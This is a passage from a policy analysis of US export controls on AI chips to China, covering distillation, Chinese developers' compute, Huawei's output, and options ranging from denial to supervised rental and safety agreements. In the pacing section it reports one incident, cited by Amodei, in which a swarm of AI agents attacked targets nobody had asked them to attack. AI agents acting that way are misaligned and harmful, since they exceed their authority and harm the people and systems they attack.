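A developer can also save compute by *distillation*, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest.

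DeepSeek measured the benefit in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. The model solved 47% of the questions from a difficult American mathematics competition after training by trial and error on problems with known answers, and 72.6% after training on answers from DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model.

The second method also took very little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. If each had 5,000 tokens, training on them once would take about 7.7 × 10^20 operations (6 × 32 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens), less than 1/4,000 of what DeepSeek V3 needed. A tenant with 757 H100s, the most a data centre can provide to restricted companies without a licence, could do it in about 43 minutes.

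DeepSeek distilled its own model, but American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American ones. Officials in Washington say distillation may in some cases infringe intellectual property rights, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). Chip licences do not affect distillation because the Chinese company needs only an account with the American developer or a reseller.

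A developer that relies mainly on distillation, training on the answers of rivals' models, can stay close behind those rivals but will find it hard to overtake them. The R1 paper concludes that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training, both of which need a lot of compute.

### When the limits should start to show

Chips last for years, so a Chinese developer can keep training on those it already has after BIS stops new sales. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after BIS brought that chip under export controls. Nvidia could sell H20s to China until April 2025, and the chips Chinese developers rented in Norway, Indonesia and Japan helped fill the gap after that.

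The best Chinese models of December 2026 are not a test of the November 2026 rule, because existing rentals can continue without a licence until 17 February 2027. If a developer loses its chips then, the first model affected might be one it would have trained in spring 2027 and released in the second half of that year.

Forecasts of the gap between Chinese and American models have changed much faster than the models themselves can. In July 2026, analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap within weeks. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it might widen to nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes the pessimism to two simultaneous measures. The US government was restricting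 rented chips while American developers were blocking distillation, so Chinese companies risked losing both. If the gap does widen in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

The effect of the chip controls could grow even if BIS does not tighten them. CSIS expects that, if present trends continue, training a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030. A Chinese developer could then no longer make up for having few chips by using half of them for one training run.

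The earlier formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the controls have delayed Chinese developers so far. The five largest have a tenth of the compute of their American counterparts. If they could have afforded a quarter as much compute as the American companies without controls, the controls have reduced their compute by a factor of 2.5, equivalent to about five months of progress. If they could have afforded half as much, the delay would be nearly nine months. A precise estimate would require knowing how much the Chinese companies would have spent without controls, which the companies themselves probably don't know.

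### DeepSeek

People who think the controls have failed often cite DeepSeek, because it trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The report acknowledges that this figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

DeepSeek's engineers saved compute by using only a small part of V3's weights for each token and by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. They also had the chips exchange data while calculating, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (15%) for this communication. Better networking hardware could have freed some of those units for calculation.

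SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o by averaging their scores on four benchmarks, each scaled so that the best result is 100. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 95.5, and V3, released seven months later, scored 94.1. A small, efficient company had nearly matched an American product, though by then GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model.

DeepSeek itself blames the controls for holding it back. IFP, a Washington think tank, quotes its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had an interest in saying this, since a company gains sympathy by blaming a foreign government. But the *DeepSeek-V3.2* paper of December 2025 admits, more specifically, that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek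 had used less compute to train it. The company planned to fix this with a larger training run.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but had gone back to Nvidia chips for training after persistent technical problems.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, more than four times as many as V3. Its earlier model, K2, had 1 trillion weights and used 32 billion of them for each token. According to the *Kimi K2* paper (2025), Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with H800s. That works out to about 3 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than for V3.

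Critics suspected that K3 owed its quality to distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on a Chinese news site, reports Moonshot's reply that the gains came from its own designs. One of these designs is a method of attention, the step in which a model looks back over the text so far. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports that the method could cut the memory needed to keep track of that text by up to 75% and generate very long texts up to six times as fast. This greatly helps a company with few chips, because each chip can serve more users.

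佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the distillation theory, because Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their defences. The timing weakens the theory but does not disprove it, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved or found ways around them.

Other evidence in the same column suggests a chip shortage. Between late July and October, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper "Flash" models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released flagships. A shortage would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to compete on price.

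K3 also affected American policy. In August a US agency began mapping how Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects this review to the model's release. Three months later BIS announced its limit on rentals. Chips were already harder to get. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had climbed to $2.8 million before the announcement.

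### ByteDance's Seed

ByteDance, whose AI research group is called Seed, has far more money than DeepSeek or Moonshot. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company planned to spend 85 billion yuan, about $12 billion, on AI processors in 2026. That would buy 400,000 H200s at $30,000 each. BIS had approved 150,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for ByteDance by May, and China had let in only a fraction of those. The two governments therefore probably limit how many American chips ByteDance owns more than its budget does.

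Its researchers have put a lot of work into using chips efficiently. *MegaScale* (2024) describes training a 175-billion-weight model on 12,288 chips at 55% of their full speed, compared with about 41% for widely used software. That is equivalent to having about a third more chips, which is a large saving for a company of this size but far too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

ByteDance also needs chips to serve its users. Everlyn and colleagues put the number of people using its Doubao chatbot at 345 million a month. The company said in December 2025 that its models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day. One of its Seed models uses 20 billion weights for each token. If that were typical of its models, and the chips ran at 20% of their peak 8-bit speed, ByteDance would have needed about 58,000 H100s to answer users, in addition to any it used for training.

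Everlyn and colleagues also report that one tenant leases a fifth of all data-centre capacity in China, which would be nearly 5 gigawatts, and that it files no public accounts in the United States. The description fits ByteDance. A company with that much space and money at home would have little need for data centres in Norway and Iceland if it could fill its Chinese ones with Nvidia's best chips.

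### Huawei's output

Huawei makes the most important Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will equal 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or between 1% and 2.3% of the 6.89 million for the United States. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's output would be roughly 180,000 to 460,000 of its Ascend 910C chips.

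*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a more optimistic case in which Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would provide only 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman, finds that individual Chinese chips have been closing the gap in both computing power and data transfer. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. China can probably make more processor dies than it can turn into finished AI chips, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Its own memory makers may ease this shortage in 2027 and 2028.

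Some critics think the controls have helped Huawei. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that they pushed Chinese companies towards self-reliance and new methods that need less hardware. The argument has some merit, because a Chinese data centre that could buy any number of B200s would have little reason to settle for Huawei's Ascend chips, and each new customer gives Huawei money and helps it find faults in its software.

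China wanted its own chips well before the US export controls of October 2022. The government set up a large investment fund for the industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. Huawei also appears to sell nearly everything it can make, so more demand would do little to increase its output at present. The United States limits that output directly through its controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. IFP therefore expects that selling H200s to China would add to the country's total compute and do little to slow its chip industry.

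The controls on AI chips have probably given Huawei more customers and better software than it would otherwise have had, while the controls on equipment and memory have kept its production down. If Chinese factories overcome the memory shortage, Huawei could have enough chips to supply those customers.

### Developers outside China

The controls also affect companies and researchers with no ties to China. The effect on them is hard to study because a start-up that can't get a server rarely announces it.

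Since 19 November 2026, a small company in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or São Paulo has needed a licence to buy even one server with eight B200s. Suppose the server costs $400,000 and the licence takes 90 days. At $4 an hour per chip, renting eight B200s during the wait would cost about $69,000, or 17% of the price of the server. If the supplier decided that one small sale wasn't worth the paperwork, the company would have to keep renting, at a cost of about $560,000 over two years. It would still have access to compute, but at a higher price and on terms set by a cloud provider, often an American one.

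Some of these companies may find chips easier to rent for a while. Nanos and colleagues report that operators in South-East Asia that had signed up Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A local start-up could rent these chips without a licence, though it would need one to buy them. The longer-term outlook is worse, because banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and there will be fewer chips to rent if those data centres aren't built.

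In the Gulf, a developer's prospects depend on whom it works for. G42 no longer needs licences, but a start-up in Abu Dhabi must either get one for its own advanced chips or rent from G42 or Microsoft. BIS finds a few large operators easier to supervise than many small ones, but the large operators then decide which local developers get compute and how much they pay.

**India** is not among the five countries and three country groups that now need licences, so an Indian company can import B200s freely unless a restricted company owns the importer or will use the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted Indian companies much more. In April 2025 the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. That was 2.4 times what one buyer could have imported in a year under the rule's exception for small orders, so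 Sarvam's supplier would have needed a licence or trusted status, even though the project had no Chinese connection.

Such limits could do considerable damage even in countries with small AI industries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Singapore and the Gulf states had all made AI plans that depended on getting more compute. It warns that limits might push them towards open-source models, to which China is the largest contributor.

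Export controls are only one reason these developers struggle to get chips. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, warns that rising chip costs could price researchers and scientists out of the market even in the United States, and wants Congress to fund more public computing. A university in Brazil might be unable to afford a B200 server whatever BIS did. To measure the effect of the licence requirement, an analyst could compare how prices and delivery times changed after November 2026 in Malaysia and in a similar country that needs no licence, such as the Philippines.

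### Chinese models on American chips

A Chinese developer doesn't need its own chips to reach foreign users. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services have given Chinese models a platform to spread worldwide. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, a cloud company in Texas or Frankfurt can download them and sell access. American hosts such as Fireworks already do this on a large scale.

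The limit on rentals does not appear to stop a host in Germany from serving Kimi K3 to its own customers. The limit covers compute that a data centre provides to or for a restricted company, and this host would be serving the model for itself. K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, so each copy needs at least two servers with eight B200s each. A host could run a thousand copies on 16,000 B200s without Moonshot renting a single chip, and no estimate of Chinese compute would include those chips.

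The arrangement costs Moonshot money because the host collects most of the revenue. Lambert thinks the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and a company that gives its models away still has to pay for the next training run. But if the American aim is to stop Chinese models from becoming the world's standard, chip licences won't achieve it, because a German company that prefers Kimi can run it on chips that BIS allows it to buy freely.

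## Choosing how strict the controls should be

US officials disagree about how much American computing power Chinese companies should have. Some want to deny China as much of it as possible. Others would sell it chips to keep it dependent on American technology, or rent it chips that stay where an American company can monitor and disconnect them. Current policy mixes these approaches. BIS licenses H200s for China and limits rentals from data centres abroad, but not from those in the United States.

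### Denial

Supporters of denial want China to have as few advanced chips as possible over the next few years, whether it buys, rents or smuggles them. Many are thinking of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group describes this as a spectrum, from using AI to write code, which developers have done for years, to full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help. Full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near. If it arrives, the country with more chips could run more of this research and pull ahead.

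Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, connects denial with safety. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes *pacing*, in which developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

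If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the American lead shrinks. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei therefore wants Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and rentals from data centres abroad. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

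Anthropic would profit if China were denied chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the AI race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and claims a potential market of $30 trillion. It competes with Chinese open models and rents most of its chips, so while supply is short, it benefits if fewer chips go to China. But Anthropic has also turned away business. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, said it had stopped serving companies majority-owned from China and other restricted regions, wherever in the world those companies operate.

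Many members of Congress support the same policy for different reasons. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening statements at a hearing on 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, described a race that will have a winner and said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the Chinese military using American AI and accused Nvidia of putting profit before security.

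These reasons would justify different rules. If the problem is the Chinese military, BIS could still approve a sale to a company if it was confident the company had no military customers. If the problem is a race between countries, BIS should refuse all large Chinese developers, because every one of them is a rival. Senators don't profit from chip sales, but they do have to consider voters' opinions. Rhodium Group connects the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections with anger at large technology companies and new data centres.

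### Sale

At the same hearing, Nvidia's chief executive set out three principles in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He wrote that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, and that open models help American researchers innovate and examine AI for safety. The second principle implies some limit on sales to China, so Huang and supporters of denial disagree about how much to sell.

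According to Rhodium Group, Huang and his allies see self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. On that view, there is no short period when a lead matters more than usual, and tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made a similar argument for sales to the United Arab Emirates. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* quotes him as saying that the sales would "cement American technology as the global standard". The argument fits the Emirates better than China, whose government wants its own standard.

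Sales also pay for research. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue that the present controls let important technology leak to China while weakening American companies' incentive to invest. The controls cost Nvidia little revenue at the moment. Its licensed sales to China were about 2% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, and while chips are scarce it can sell other customers most of what China doesn't buy. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand.

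Nvidia has much more revenue at stake in the policy than it has recently earned from sales in China. By May 2026, companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, including some of AMD's. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would bring in about $102 billion, nearly as much as Nvidia's data-centre business earns in a quarter. The US government also has a financial interest, because it planned to take 25% of the revenue when it decided to allow these sales, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

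Huang conceded to the committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). In his written statement, he said no company could stop this alone. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and he listed new safeguards, including a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

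Senators also questioned Jensen Huang about an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November. He wrote that he had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information. The affair is a reason to have someone other than Nvidia check its customers, but does not affect the argument about dependence.

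### Supervised rental

Under supervised rental, a Chinese company could use B200s in a data centre run by Amazon or Microsoft but could not take possession of them. The provider would know how many chips the company used and could disconnect the company if it broke the conditions or the US government ordered a cut-off. BIS could also cap the number of chips and lower the cap later, which it can't do after a sale.

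Huang defended remote access at the hearing as part of earlier policy. Rhodium Group considers a deal in which Chinese companies rent through *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies. Demand would be strong. Rogelberg cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies will double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029.

American cloud providers would gain most, because the policy would send them customers who now rent in Norway or Malaysia. Nvidia would also gain, since the providers buy its chips. Amazon and Google have mixed interests, because they would earn rent from Chinese developers but have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which competes with those developers.

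Supervising remote access depends on closing the other routes to advanced chips. A company that can smuggle 10,000 B200s into China or rent them through a front company has little reason to accept an American provider's conditions. Rhodium Group therefore argues that either of the policies it studied would first require action against smuggling and unregulated rentals.

### Rhodium's estimates for 2027 and 2030

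In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how two policies would change the compute gap, which it measures as the total AI compute installed in the United States divided by the total compute available to Chinese companies.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and steers Chinese companies that rent computing power towards American hyperscalers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two projections for 2030, one assuming weak growth in China's own chip production and one assuming strong growth.

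The first column of figures in the table comes from Rhodium. The second restates each ratio as units of Chinese compute for every 100 units in the United States. The last uses the previous section's rough formula to convert the compute gap into months.

| Year and Chinese chip growth | Policy | Gap | Chinese compute per 100 US units | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Transactional | 7 times | 14 | 10 months |
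| 2027 | Strict | 12 times | 8 | 13 months |
| 2030, weak growth | Transactional | 5 times | 20 | 9 months |
| 2030, weak growth | Strict | 17 times | 6 | 15 months |
| 2030, strong growth | Transactional | 3 times | 33 | 6 months |
| 2030, strong growth | Strict | 5 times | 20 | 9 months |

**In 2027, the size of the gap depends mostly on enforcement.** China will still make few chips of its own, so its total depends on what it can import, rent or smuggle. The estimate of a 12-fold gap assumes that the US government stops most of this. If the government achieved only half of the assumed reduction from 14 units to 8, China would have 11 units and the gap would be about 9-fold. BIS has a small staff and a poor record against smuggling, so 9 may be a better estimate than 12.

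Rhodium puts American compute at 6 times China's. That gap could widen to 12 times even while China's compute grew. If American compute tripled while the gap doubled, for example, China would have 50% more compute than it has now.

**In 2030, China's factories matter about as much as American policy.** The strict policy leaves China with 14 fewer units than the transactional one if factory growth is weak, and 13 fewer if it is strong. Under either policy, strong growth gives China 13 or 14 more units than weak growth. This comparison assumes the United States has the same amount of compute in every case.

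The transactional figures probably overstate the American advantage, because they count chips that Chinese companies rent in the United States on both sides of the ratio. If 14 of China's 33 units were in American buildings, companies from other countries would have the other 86 of the 100 units there, and the ratio would be 2.6 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

The two results of 5 times are the most useful for choosing a policy. If strict controls caused China's chip production to grow strongly and looser controls kept it weak, the 2030 gap would be 5 times under either policy, so strict controls would give a larger lead in 2027 but not in 2030. If China's production grew at the same rate under both policies, strict controls would make the 2030 gap 1.7 to 3.4 times as large as it would be under looser controls.

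Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's technology advisers to keep the United States somewhere between the two policies, while China continues to build its own industry.

### Whether sales would slow China's chip industry

Sales could slow Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers and the money they need to improve. An article in Lawfare makes a related argument against denial, that three years of restrictions pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient set of AI technologies and that the gap narrowed. As evidence, it reports that Chinese open models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

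That figure shows that Chinese models are popular with developers who choose on price and quality. It is weak evidence that China is self-sufficient in chips, because Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia's H800s and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after trying Huawei's.

Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen Chinese developers' incentive to acquire AI capability, because they deepen the dependence that drives it. This is plausible, but a stronger incentive can't produce chips without the machines and memory needed to make them, and Huawei already has buyers for nearly all its output.

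The Chinese government also limits how far sales can displace Huawei. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Beijing has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill only the remaining gap. If Chinese companies need a million chips and Huawei can make 600,000, Beijing can allow in 400,000 Nvidia chips and reduce that number as Huawei expands. Huawei would lose no sales, and China would have 400,000 more chips.

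Equipment controls affect production more directly. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines, an older generation than ASML's extreme ultraviolet ones, can print millions of high-end dies in 2026. It recommends controlling machines by their performance, applying a presumption of denial to the whole country and stopping foreign companies from servicing machines already there. If the US government wants the 17-fold gap in 2030, it needs measures like these as well as strict chip licensing.

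The case for selling Nvidia chips to China could improve around 2028, if Chinese chipmakers overcome their memory shortage and have more chips than orders. Nvidia might then take business from Huawei, but only if Beijing allowed it.

### What it would cost to withdraw rented chips

A threat to disconnect Chinese customers is useful only if the United States can tolerate the consequences of carrying it out. The November 2026 rule gives some early evidence of those consequences. Nanos and colleagues report undelivered servers, unwanted chips and suspended loans in South-East Asia.

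Most of those losses fall on operators and lenders outside the United States. Supervised rental would move the risk to Amazon, Microsoft and their competitors. Suppose one of them rents 100,000 B200s to Chinese companies at $4 an hour each, earning $3.5 billion a year. If the government ended the rentals and the provider took three months to find new customers, the provider would lose about $880 million in revenue. If the new customers paid a quarter less, it would also lose about $880 million a year from then on.

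A large cloud company could survive losing its Chinese customers, especially while chips are scarce. But it would lobby against an order to cut them off, and the lobbying would grow with its Chinese business. China could increase the harm to the United States by restricting rare earths, as it has before. The American threat to cut off access would therefore be hardest to carry out when Chinese companies depended most on that access.

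The government could keep the cost down through the licence terms. It could limit rental contracts to three months, so it could end access by declining to renew. It could also cap restricted companies' share of each provider's AI chips at, say, 5%, and publish what conduct would lead it to reduce a customer's allowance. Cutting one customer's allowance by a tenth would be a more believable threat than disconnecting everyone at once.

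No contract can take back the models a customer has already trained, so supervised rental is safer for running models than for training them.

### Whether a temporary lead has lasting value

Strict controls add three to six months to the American lead, according to the calculations in the table. The value of those months depends on whether the United States can use them to achieve something lasting.

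Self-improvement can widen the gap between American and Chinese models without lengthening the American lead in time. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and research doubles in speed once a model reaches a certain level. For six months only the Americans have such a model, and they make as much progress as would previously have taken 12 months. Then Chinese developers reach the same level and speed up too. They are still six months behind, but the gap between the two countries' best models is now twice as large. The lead would also get longer if the speed of research depended on the number of chips, or if the Americans kept their new methods secret.

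Supporters of denial think such a difference could be decisive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how a somewhat better model would turn into military domination. He adds that manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. Rhodium's layer-by-layer comparison in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) supports this last point. It rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, but China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy.

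A short lead can be useful even if it isn't decisive. If an American model can find a new kind of software weakness six months before a Chinese one, defenders have six months to repair important systems. The lead helps only if they make those repairs, which chip controls cannot ensure.

American developers could also use a lead to slow down, but doing so would use up the lead. If they were 13 months ahead and slowed down until China caught up, they would gain 13 months for safety work. That would barely reach the lower end of Amodei's year or two, and he also wants the United States to stay ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. By either standard, strict controls can't provide enough time without some Chinese restraint.

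Strict controls also don't cause anyone to slow AI development. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht notes that President Trump has shown no interest in pacing and that Congress seems unlikely to act in time. If the United States adopted Amodei's chip policy without his speed limits, American developers could use the larger lead to go faster.

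### Whether controls help or hinder an agreement on AI safety

Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China's first response was hostile. According to Stan, its commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down.

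Under a safety agreement, China would have to limit its AI development while it was behind the United States. If the agreement failed, the United States could use its larger stock of chips to pull further ahead. The wider the gap, the greater this risk is for China. But if the gap were very small, many American politicians would refuse to slow down. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that any American pause requires China to show restraint in return.

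Controls could help if the United States offered to relax them in return for limits it could verify. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and recommends using the threat of tighter trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. China would have to believe both the threat and the promise to stop if it agreed. Scott told the Senate hearing that the United States should shut the door on chip sales and throw away the key. A Chinese negotiator who believed him would expect the ban to be permanent and have no reason to offer anything to get it lifted.

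Lifland proposes a different order, in which the United States would first pause its own AI research, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume its research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. This would make cooperation easier to propose, but the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China would respond.

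Whichever comes first, each government will want to check what the other is doing. In the interview with Leicht, Scott Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools that would allow deliberate pacing of AI development. Singer also thinks China's position may change if its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

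Chip policy affects how hard the checks would be. An inspector can start with sales records and serial numbers for licensed chips, and with bills for rented ones. Smuggled chips have false records, and only China holds the records for Huawei's chips. Denying China chips leaves fewer to find but encourages both smuggling and the use of Huawei chips. Supervised rental gives the American side the clearest records. China would want equally good records of American chips, but no US licensing policy provides them.

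The two governments have made a small start. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. A hotline works regardless of the compute gap and doesn't require either country to change its chip policy.
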